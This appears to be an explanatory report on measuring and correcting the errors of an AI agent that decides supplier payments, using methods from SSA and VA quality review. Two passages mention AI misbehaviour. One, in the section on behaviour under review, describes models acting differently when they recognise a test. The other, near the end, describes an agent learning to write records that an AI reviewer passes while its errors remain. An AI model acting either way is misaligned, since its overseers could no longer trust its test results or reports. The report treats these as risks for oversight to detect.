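An agent with a growing memory may have no stable baseline. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) argues that fixed baselines are useless for agents that naturally drift as they interact, and proposes charts that adapt. With an adapting baseline, however, the payment company could miss a slow rise in errors. An agent whose error rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a month never looks unusual compared with the previous quarter, but after a year its error rate has gone from 5% to 7.4%. The company should therefore also keep a fixed limit at the highest error rate it will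 accept.

### Intervals that allow repeated checks

Charts and running totals show that something has probably changed, but managers also want to know a new version's error rate as soon as possible. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% risk of missing the true rate only if they look at the results once, at a planned time. If they look every day and stop when the answer seems clear, the risk is higher because each extra look is another chance to be misled.

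A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that stays valid however often people check the results. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against a particular error rate, say 5%. Each reviewed decision that turns out wrong multiplies the gambler's money by 1.38, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.98. If the true rate is 5%, the bets are fair, because 0.05 × 1.38 + 0.95 × 0.98 = 1. A gambler making fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20, no matter how long the game lasts. So if the money reaches $20, the company can rule out an error rate of 5%.

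The company runs the same game against every possible error rate, and the rates it hasn't ruled out form the interval. Ameur and colleagues use a more elaborate version with bets in both directions, several bet sizes and the AI reviewer's verdicts.

The confidence sequence was tested on 200 simulated streams of up to 3,000 runs, with the interval checked after every run. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate at every check in 53.5% of the streams, while the confidence sequence did so in 99.5%. However, the confidence sequence was wider on average at the final check, so a company that will look only once should use the ordinary interval.

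The guarantee requires that the agent not change and that its tasks be independent draws from the same source. Ameur and colleagues say that updates to the agent break this condition. If 1,500 reviews come from a version with a 5% error rate and the next 1,500 from one with 7%, the interval will settle around 6%, which is neither version's error rate.

The gambler also reacts slowly to a late change. If the error rate is 7% from the start, the money reaches $20 after about 800 reviews on average. But after 1,000 reviews at 5%, the gambler typically has less than five cents left, and it then takes about 1,600 reviews at 7% to reach $20. The company should therefore start a new confidence sequence after every change it logs. For changes it doesn't know about, CUSUM works better, because its total never falls below zero, so it has no old losses to make up.

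### Testing an update

When the company knows an update is coming, it can learn much more from its reviews by running both versions on the same requests. Suppose that on 1,000 requests, both versions get the same 40 wrong, the old version alone gets another 10 wrong, and the new version alone gets another 30 wrong. Their error rates are 5% and 7%, as before. But the shared errors cancel out and neither version can get easier requests by luck, so the chance of detecting the difference rises from 47% to about 89%.

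Reviewers can save more time by reading only the requests on which the versions disagree. *RADE* (2026) uses the share of such requests as a simple measure of drift. In this example the share is 4%, so running both versions on 25,000 requests would produce about 1,000 disagreements. Where one version pays and the other refuses, one of them must be wrong. A month's reviews would then measure the difference between the two error rates to within about 0.25 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points for two separate samples of 1,000.

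This method can't measure the error rate, because nobody reads the requests on which both versions make the same mistake. *RADE* also points out that comparing types of outcome misses changes in content. Two versions could pay different amounts on the same invoice, so the company should compare the amounts as well.

Even an update that makes the agent more accurate will make some decisions worse. A new version with a 4% error rate might fix 25 of the old version's errors per 1,000 requests and introduce 15 new ones, including refusals of suppliers who never had a problem before. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked across six model updates and six benchmarks for a sign, such as low confidence, that would show which answers had become worse. No single sign worked across all the tasks and updates. The company will therefore have to review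 the requests that the two versions decide differently.

The company should also keep a fixed set of perhaps 500 past requests with settled answers, including examples of every fault its reviewers have found, and run the agent on them after each change to the model, instructions or tools. Software can mark the results, so this takes no reviewers' time. The Tutorial advises checking whether the new decision is acceptable rather than whether its wording resembles the old one. The company must also store the evidence as it was when the agent first decided. Otherwise, when the agent is rerun on an invoice the company has since paid, it will find the payment and refuse the invoice as a duplicate.

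A fixed test set becomes less useful as engineers tune the agent to pass it and as new kinds of request appear. *RADE* therefore recommends testing on fresh cases as well. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes an automatic gate that blocks any update that fails set standards for safety and performance. Such a gate can miss problems that its tests don't detect, as with the 2026 Claude Code changes, where the instruction to keep answers short had passed Anthropic's pre-release tests.

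After the update goes live, the company needs a fresh random sample to measure the new error rate. It can learn more by introducing the new version gradually, which Anthropic has also promised to do for changes that might make its agent less capable. If software randomly splits requests evenly between the two versions for a month, both get the same mix of requests and the same reviewers. An error rate of 7% for the new version and 5% for the old one would suggest that the update is causing more errors. If both rates are 7%, the company should look for another cause, such as more disputed invoices or stricter reviewers.

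### When behaviour differs under review

All these tests assume that the agent behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary work. Ho and colleagues warn that human adjudicators may take more care with the kinds of cases they think reviewers over-sample, and less with the rest. Measured accuracy could then rise while accuracy on the unreviewed cases falls. AI models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave differently than in real use.

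The monthly random sample is largely safe from this, because software draws it after the agent has decided. The fixed set and the comparisons between versions are more exposed, because a test system might use invented supplier names, old dates or a payment tool that never moves money, any of which could show the agent that it is being tested.

The company can check whether the test system changes the agent's behaviour by taking 2,000 requests the agent recently decided live and running the same version on them twice in the test system. If the two test runs differ from each other on 2% of requests, that is the agent's normal inconsistency. If each run differs from the live decisions on 5%, something about the test system is changing the agent's behaviour. The cause may be harmless, such as a missing document, and reviewers can look for it in the requests where the test runs match each other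 but not the live decision. Until they find it, the company shouldn't rely on the test results to predict how an update will behave with real money.

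## Acting on what the review finds

The payment company can now estimate its agent's error rate and notice when it changes, but suppliers gain nothing until somebody acts on the results. Disability agencies respond to errors by correcting the file, telling the adjudicator, training staff and rewriting unclear policy. SSA can eventually take the work away from a state agency that keeps failing.

### From one file to a failing agency

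When SSA's reviewer returns the warehouse worker's file because it doesn't describe the old dispatcher job, the reviewer also explains the fault to the state agency (SSA, 2020). If the agency sends the file back incomplete, the reviewer returns it again, lists the remaining work and follows up after 60 days, according to SSA's *Disability Quality Review (DQR) Subsequent Returns* (2026).

To help later claimants as well as the one whose case was reviewed, Ho and colleagues recommend giving adjudicators quick feedback on both good and bad decisions, and including the support staff who worked on the case. One agency sent its error memoranda only to the judge, so its staff attorneys learned nothing from them. SSA's judges have a web tool, How MI Doing, that shows which of their decisions were sent back and suggests training on the issue involved. If many adjudicators make the same mistake, the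 policy itself may be unclear. SSA traced some persistent errors to ambiguous policy and clarified it.

When a state agency's accuracy falls below the threshold for one quarter, SSA may ask for an improvement plan. After two consecutive quarters below the threshold, SSA notifies the agency in writing, looks for patterns in its group I errors, arranges training and allows six months for the plan to work.

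The test for taking the work away is stricter, because the agency must miss both the accuracy threshold and at least one of the two processing-time thresholds, one for each benefit programme. A state that decides claims quickly but badly would therefore get help but would not lose the work by this route. The timetable comes from four SSA regulations: *Action we will take if a State agency does not meet the standards* (1991), *Substantial Failure* (1991), *Hearings and Appeals* (1991) and *Assumption of Disability Determination Function*.

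| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Two consecutive quarters below the thresholds | 6 months |
| Support from SSA | Up to 12 months |
| Adjustment period, when the thresholds don't apply | 3 months |
| Two more consecutive quarters below the thresholds | 6 to 12 months |
| Time for the state to request a hearing | 30 days |
| Wait before SSA can take over | At least 180 days |

With the full year of support, the procedure takes 34 to 40 months, not counting the hearing. A company that upgraded from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 in spring 2026 used the older model for at most two and a half months. At that pace, the company would go through about 13 models in 34 months, and the procedure would end with a verdict on a model it had stopped using more than two years earlier.

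SSA is slow to act because one bad quarter may be chance, examiners need time to learn, and somebody has to take over the state's claims. An agent doesn't need time to learn, but the company does need a replacement for it. People who can decide 1,000 cases a month can't take over a million, so switching off the agent would stop nearly all payments. The company should keep the previous version ready to run and decide in advance which results will make it switch back.

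### Reviewing before the harm is done

Review can take place while the adjudicator is still working on a case, after the decision but before anyone carries it out, or later. For the earliest kind, SSA's regional staff draw random samples of unfinished cases and check whether the evidence supports the draft decision. Errors caught at this stage never reach the claimant, and the adjudicator still remembers the file. But the review can delay the case and, if the reviewer pushes too hard, interfere with the adjudicator's independence.

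Pre-effectuation review takes place after the adjudicator decides a case but before the first payment. The Appeals Council has 60 days for it, and SSA's *Quality Review Process* (2026) applies the same principle to the state agencies' sampled cases. Staff can put a case into effect by accident before it is reviewed, and SSA's *Program Operations Manual System (POMS)* has a separate section on reviewing such cases. Review after payment causes no delay, but the adjudicator may have forgotten the case by the time the feedback arrives. Ho and colleagues conclude from research on performance management that earlier review is generally more effective.

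Earlier review also avoids having to take money back. VA must propose the change before ending a survivor's benefit that it granted by mistake, and the family has a limited time to request a hearing, as the attorney Claire Hillan Sosa explains in WHQR's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026). The wrong payments continue until VA corrects its mistakes. The VA Office of Inspector General (2026) reviewed cases where VA had proposed or decided to reduce a veteran's payments, and put the cost of the uncorrected errors at $964,000 or more a month.

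The payment company should decide when to review each kind of action based on whether it can delay or undo that action.

| Action | Can it wait? | Can the company undo it? | When to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an established supplier | Usually, until the invoice is due | Often, by deducting the money from the next invoice | Afterwards, by sample |
| Pay into a newly changed bank account | Yes, for a few days | Rarely, if the account belongs to a fraudster | Before payment |
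| Refuse an invoice | Yes, but the supplier is already waiting | Yes, though a small supplier may have run out of cash | Within days |
| Mark a supplier as unreliable | Yes | The mark, but not the lost contracts | Before the mark takes effect |
| Email a supplier's confidential prices to a competitor | Yes | No | Before sending |

A delay also costs money. In the earlier fraud example, 50 of the 2,000 monthly payments to recently changed accounts went to fraudsters. Suppose the company holds all 2,000 for a week and writes to each supplier's old address to confirm the change. The delay costs $10 per payment, including the cost to suppliers, or $20,000 in total. The letters expose 25 of the 50 frauds, which would have cost $5,000 each, so the company avoids $125,000 in losses.

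The other 50 frauds are among almost 800,000 ordinary payments. Holding all of those payments would cost about $8 million and save at most $125,000, even if the letters worked equally well. A rule that a person must approve everything, or that every payment must wait, would therefore not be worth its cost here.

### Fifty corrections for 50,000 errors

Most of the agent's errors don't involve fraud, and the company will have carried out the decisions before anyone reviews them. Correcting the 50 errors in the random sample reduces the month's errors only from 50,000 to 49,950.

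Outside auditors leave the same gap. *Errors in disability cases for ‘painful scars’ resulted in overpayment* (Barrett, 2026) reports that VA's watchdog found VA had made at least one error in each of 17,900 disability cases over a year. This estimate gives the size of the problem, but somebody still has to find the individual veterans affected.

The sample can help with the search, because each error in it represents about 1,000 errors in the month's decisions. Suppose 20 of the 50 errors come from the agent misreading one common contract clause. That misreading has probably affected about 20,000 decisions, or between 12,000 and 31,000 allowing for sampling error. If the company can find all the requests that involve the clause, it can correct hundreds of times more errors than the reviewers saw. It is therefore worth having reviewers spend extra time on the cause of each error, even if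 they finish fewer cases.

### Sending back the whole batch

Sometimes reviewers can see that a group of decisions is bad before they know why. Factories handle this with acceptance sampling. An inspector checks a random sample from each batch, and if the sample contains more than a set number of defects, the whole batch goes back for complete inspection. *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, a tianpan.co blog post that applies the method to AI agents, traces it to Bell Labs statisticians working on Western Electric's telephone equipment in the 1920s.

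Suppose 20 suppliers change their invoice format this month, and each sends 200 invoices. The company holds the agent's decisions on these invoices, and reviewers check ten per supplier. If three or more of a supplier's ten are wrong, the reviewers check the other 190.

| Share of the batch that is wrong | Chance that reviewers check all of it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1% |
| 20% | 32% |
| 40% | 83% |
| 60% | 99% |

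Statisticians call this relationship the plan's operating characteristic curve. It shows the risk of checking a whole batch that was no worse than usual and the risk of letting a bad one through, which managers have to trade against each other. This plan nearly always catches batches in which most decisions are wrong, but it misses two-thirds of batches with a 20% error rate.

If the agent misreads one of the 20 formats and gets 60% of those invoices wrong, reviewers will read about 430 cases on average and correct about 130 errors. If they read the same number of cases chosen at random, they would correct about 22.

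The method works here because the errors are concentrated in one batch. If every decision had the same independent 5% chance of being wrong, three errors in a sample of ten would be due to chance. The rest of that batch would be no worse than any other, so checking it would waste time. The blog post similarly warns against mixing output from different workflows in one batch.

The batch also has to be small enough to check in full. The agent makes about 33,000 decisions a day, which would take the reviewers nearly three years to check. The company must also be able to hold the decisions until the sample has been reviewed, or reverse them afterwards. Acceptance sampling therefore suits new suppliers, new formats and newly connected tools better than the agent's ordinary work.

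Factories often inspect a supplier's goods less strictly after a run of good batches. A company can likewise review an agent's decisions less strictly after a run of good ones, but it should return to the stricter review whenever it changes the model or its instructions, because the old version made those good decisions.

### One fault in 8,000 decisions

VA's inspectors found at least 8,000 faulty death-benefit decisions and letters out of about 8,100. The faulty ones came from software that VA introduced in May 2020, which reads documents such as the death certificate, applies fixed rules and can grant a claim without human involvement. A person decides any claim the software can't grant. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) found that the evidence supported most of the grants, so WHQR's headline that the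 software "ruined" 98% of claims overstates the problem.

The inspectors read only 160 decisions. None described the evidence properly, and most listed just the death certificate. Because the software applies the same rules to every claim, this was almost certainly one fault repeated thousands of times, and reading more files would have added little.

The inspectors found nine payment errors in the sample, which projects to between 124 and 713 decisions. In one case, WHQR reports, the software paid a family more than $22,000 because the veteran had service-connected hypertension, although the death certificate listed pulmonary hypertension, a different condition. VA can't tell from a projection which other families it paid wrongly, but it could search its grants for other cases with that diagnosis.

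An analyst reported the missing evidence in April 2020, the month before the rollout began. The VA office in charge closed the report the same month without changing anything, because it thought the decision and the letter together listed enough evidence. VA's later quality reviews were unlikely to catch the problem, because their checklist for automated decisions mainly covered whether the software had extracted the right data and reached the right outcome. When the inspectors checked 20 more decisions from autumn 2025, they found similar errors.

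The recommendations would improve future decisions, but none includes reissuing the old letters. VA disputed part of the findings and said its automated decisions complied with the law, though it planned to improve the software by the end of October 2026. In July 2026, the VA Office of Inspector General closed its recommendations on the checklist and legal advice. The third, to fix the automation itself, remained open.

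VA removed another fault by changing the rule. Nearly all the automated decisions lacked a long explanation that VA's manual required, and VA deleted the requirement after the inspectors presented their early findings in March 2025. The inspectors agreed that a short explanation is often enough, but pointed out that the software can't identify the cases that need a longer one. A company can likewise improve its agent's score by relaxing the standard, so it should report any such change next to the new score.

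The payment company should stop the agent from deciding requests that involve the misread contract clause, correct the agent, and rerun it on past requests involving the clause. Suppose a search finds 25,000 such requests and the corrected agent decides 19,000 of them differently. Reviewers read 300 of the changed decisions and find six wrong. At that rate, applying all 19,000 changes would leave about 380 wrong decisions, and the reviewers would have read 300 files instead of 25,000. The reviewers should also read some of the 6,000 decisions that stayed the same. If a correction means asking a supplier for money back, the company should give the supplier a chance to object first.

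The search should look for the clause rather than for decisions that resemble the known errors. VA's software breaks the same rule every time, but an AI agent may misread a clause in one contract and get it right in the next.

### Teaching people and changing agents

Correcting the past 20,000 decisions doesn't prevent the same errors in later ones. When people make the decisions, prevention depends on each person receiving, understanding and remembering feedback. SSA found that sending decisions back changed judges' habits very little, and often people never get the feedback at all. VA employees, for example, can override the software that calculates disability ratings. FedScoop's *VA OIG: Improper overrides on disability claims software cause overpayment* reports that nearly 10,000 overrides in six months of 2024 were unwarranted or poorly justified. Without regular reviews, the employees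 had no way to learn which of their overrides were wrong, and some staff didn't know that VA had tools for checking overrides.

The company can change every copy of its agent at once. The easiest way is to add a sentence to the agent's instructions, such as one explaining how to read the troublesome clause. The sentence takes minutes to add or remove, but the agent may not always follow it. A rule in ordinary software is more dependable. For example, the payment tool could reject any payment above the contract price, whatever the agent decides. Such rules only work for conditions a programmer can state exactly. Further training can improve judgments that are hard to put into a rule, but its side effects are harder to predict.

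Like a new model version, any of these changes can introduce errors as well as remove them. An instruction that corrects all 20,000 errors but makes 1% of the 950,000 correct decisions wrong creates 9,500 new errors. The company's tests after each change should therefore include requests unrelated to the clause.

The reviewers' findings are valuable training material because each one pairs a real request with a carefully checked answer. In a year they will have found about 600 errors. But once engineers have trained the agent on a case, its answer to that case no longer shows how it would handle a new one. Suppose software sets aside a random 200 of the errors before the engineers see any, and they train the agent on the other 400. The new version gets 380 of those 400 right (95%), but only 90 of the 200 it never saw (45%), so the training has fixed about 45% of such errors.

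If the engineers try ten versions and keep the one that scores best on the 200 reserved cases, that score will also overstate how well that version works. The company should therefore replace the reserved cases regularly. It should also include some that were decided correctly, to catch any new errors a version makes on them. The monthly random sample stays independent because it consists of new decisions.

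Training also spreads the reviewers' own mistakes. If five of the 50 decisions they marked wrong in a month were actually right, the agent will learn five mistaken corrections and apply them to every similar request. A second person should confirm each finding before engineers train on it. Training the agent to satisfy the AI reviewer is riskier still, because the agent may learn to write records that the AI reviewer passes. The flag rate would then fall even if the errors remained, and only the human reviews would reveal them.

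### Who can fix what

SSA and the states divide the work. Under *20 C.F.R. Subpart Q—Determinations of Disability*, SSA writes the standards, pays the costs, provides training material and monitors the results. The state supplies the managers, the staff and its own quality checks, and SSA does not intend to run the office day to day. An AI agent also involves more than one organisation, but no regulation assigns responsibilities to the payment company and its software suppliers in this way, so they have to divide the work by contract.

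| Who | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | How it trained the model, its own tests, and complaints from many customers | The model itself, including whether to withdraw a version |
| Payment company | Contracts, logs, reviewers' findings and suppliers' complaints | Instructions, tools, spending limits and past payments, and whether the agent runs at all |
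| Outside auditor | Whatever the others agree or are obliged to show | Usually nothing directly, though it can publish its findings |

The payment company has to make the repairs, because nobody else can identify the suppliers it refused and pay them. It also can't wait for the developer to retrain the model, which may take months. If the model misreads a clause, the company can block requests involving that clause or send them to people the same day. But it should still report the fault to the developer, since other customers' agents may be making the same mistake and only the developer can correct the model for all of them.

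The developer usually can't tell whether a payment was right, because it has never seen the contract. The company will have to send it examples, with confidential details removed, and the agreement between the company and the developer should say how soon the developer must respond. That agreement should also give the company notice before a model changes, and the right to keep using the old version while it tests the new one.

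An auditor is most useful for checking that repairs were made. VA's inspectors keep a recommendation open until they have seen enough evidence that VA has acted on it, but they can't force VA to agree. The VA office that closed the analyst's report in April 2020 had also written the software's rules. The payment company should therefore not let the team that built its agent close a fault report on its own. Someone outside that team should first rerun the agent on the cases that exposed the fault and check that the suppliers have been paid.
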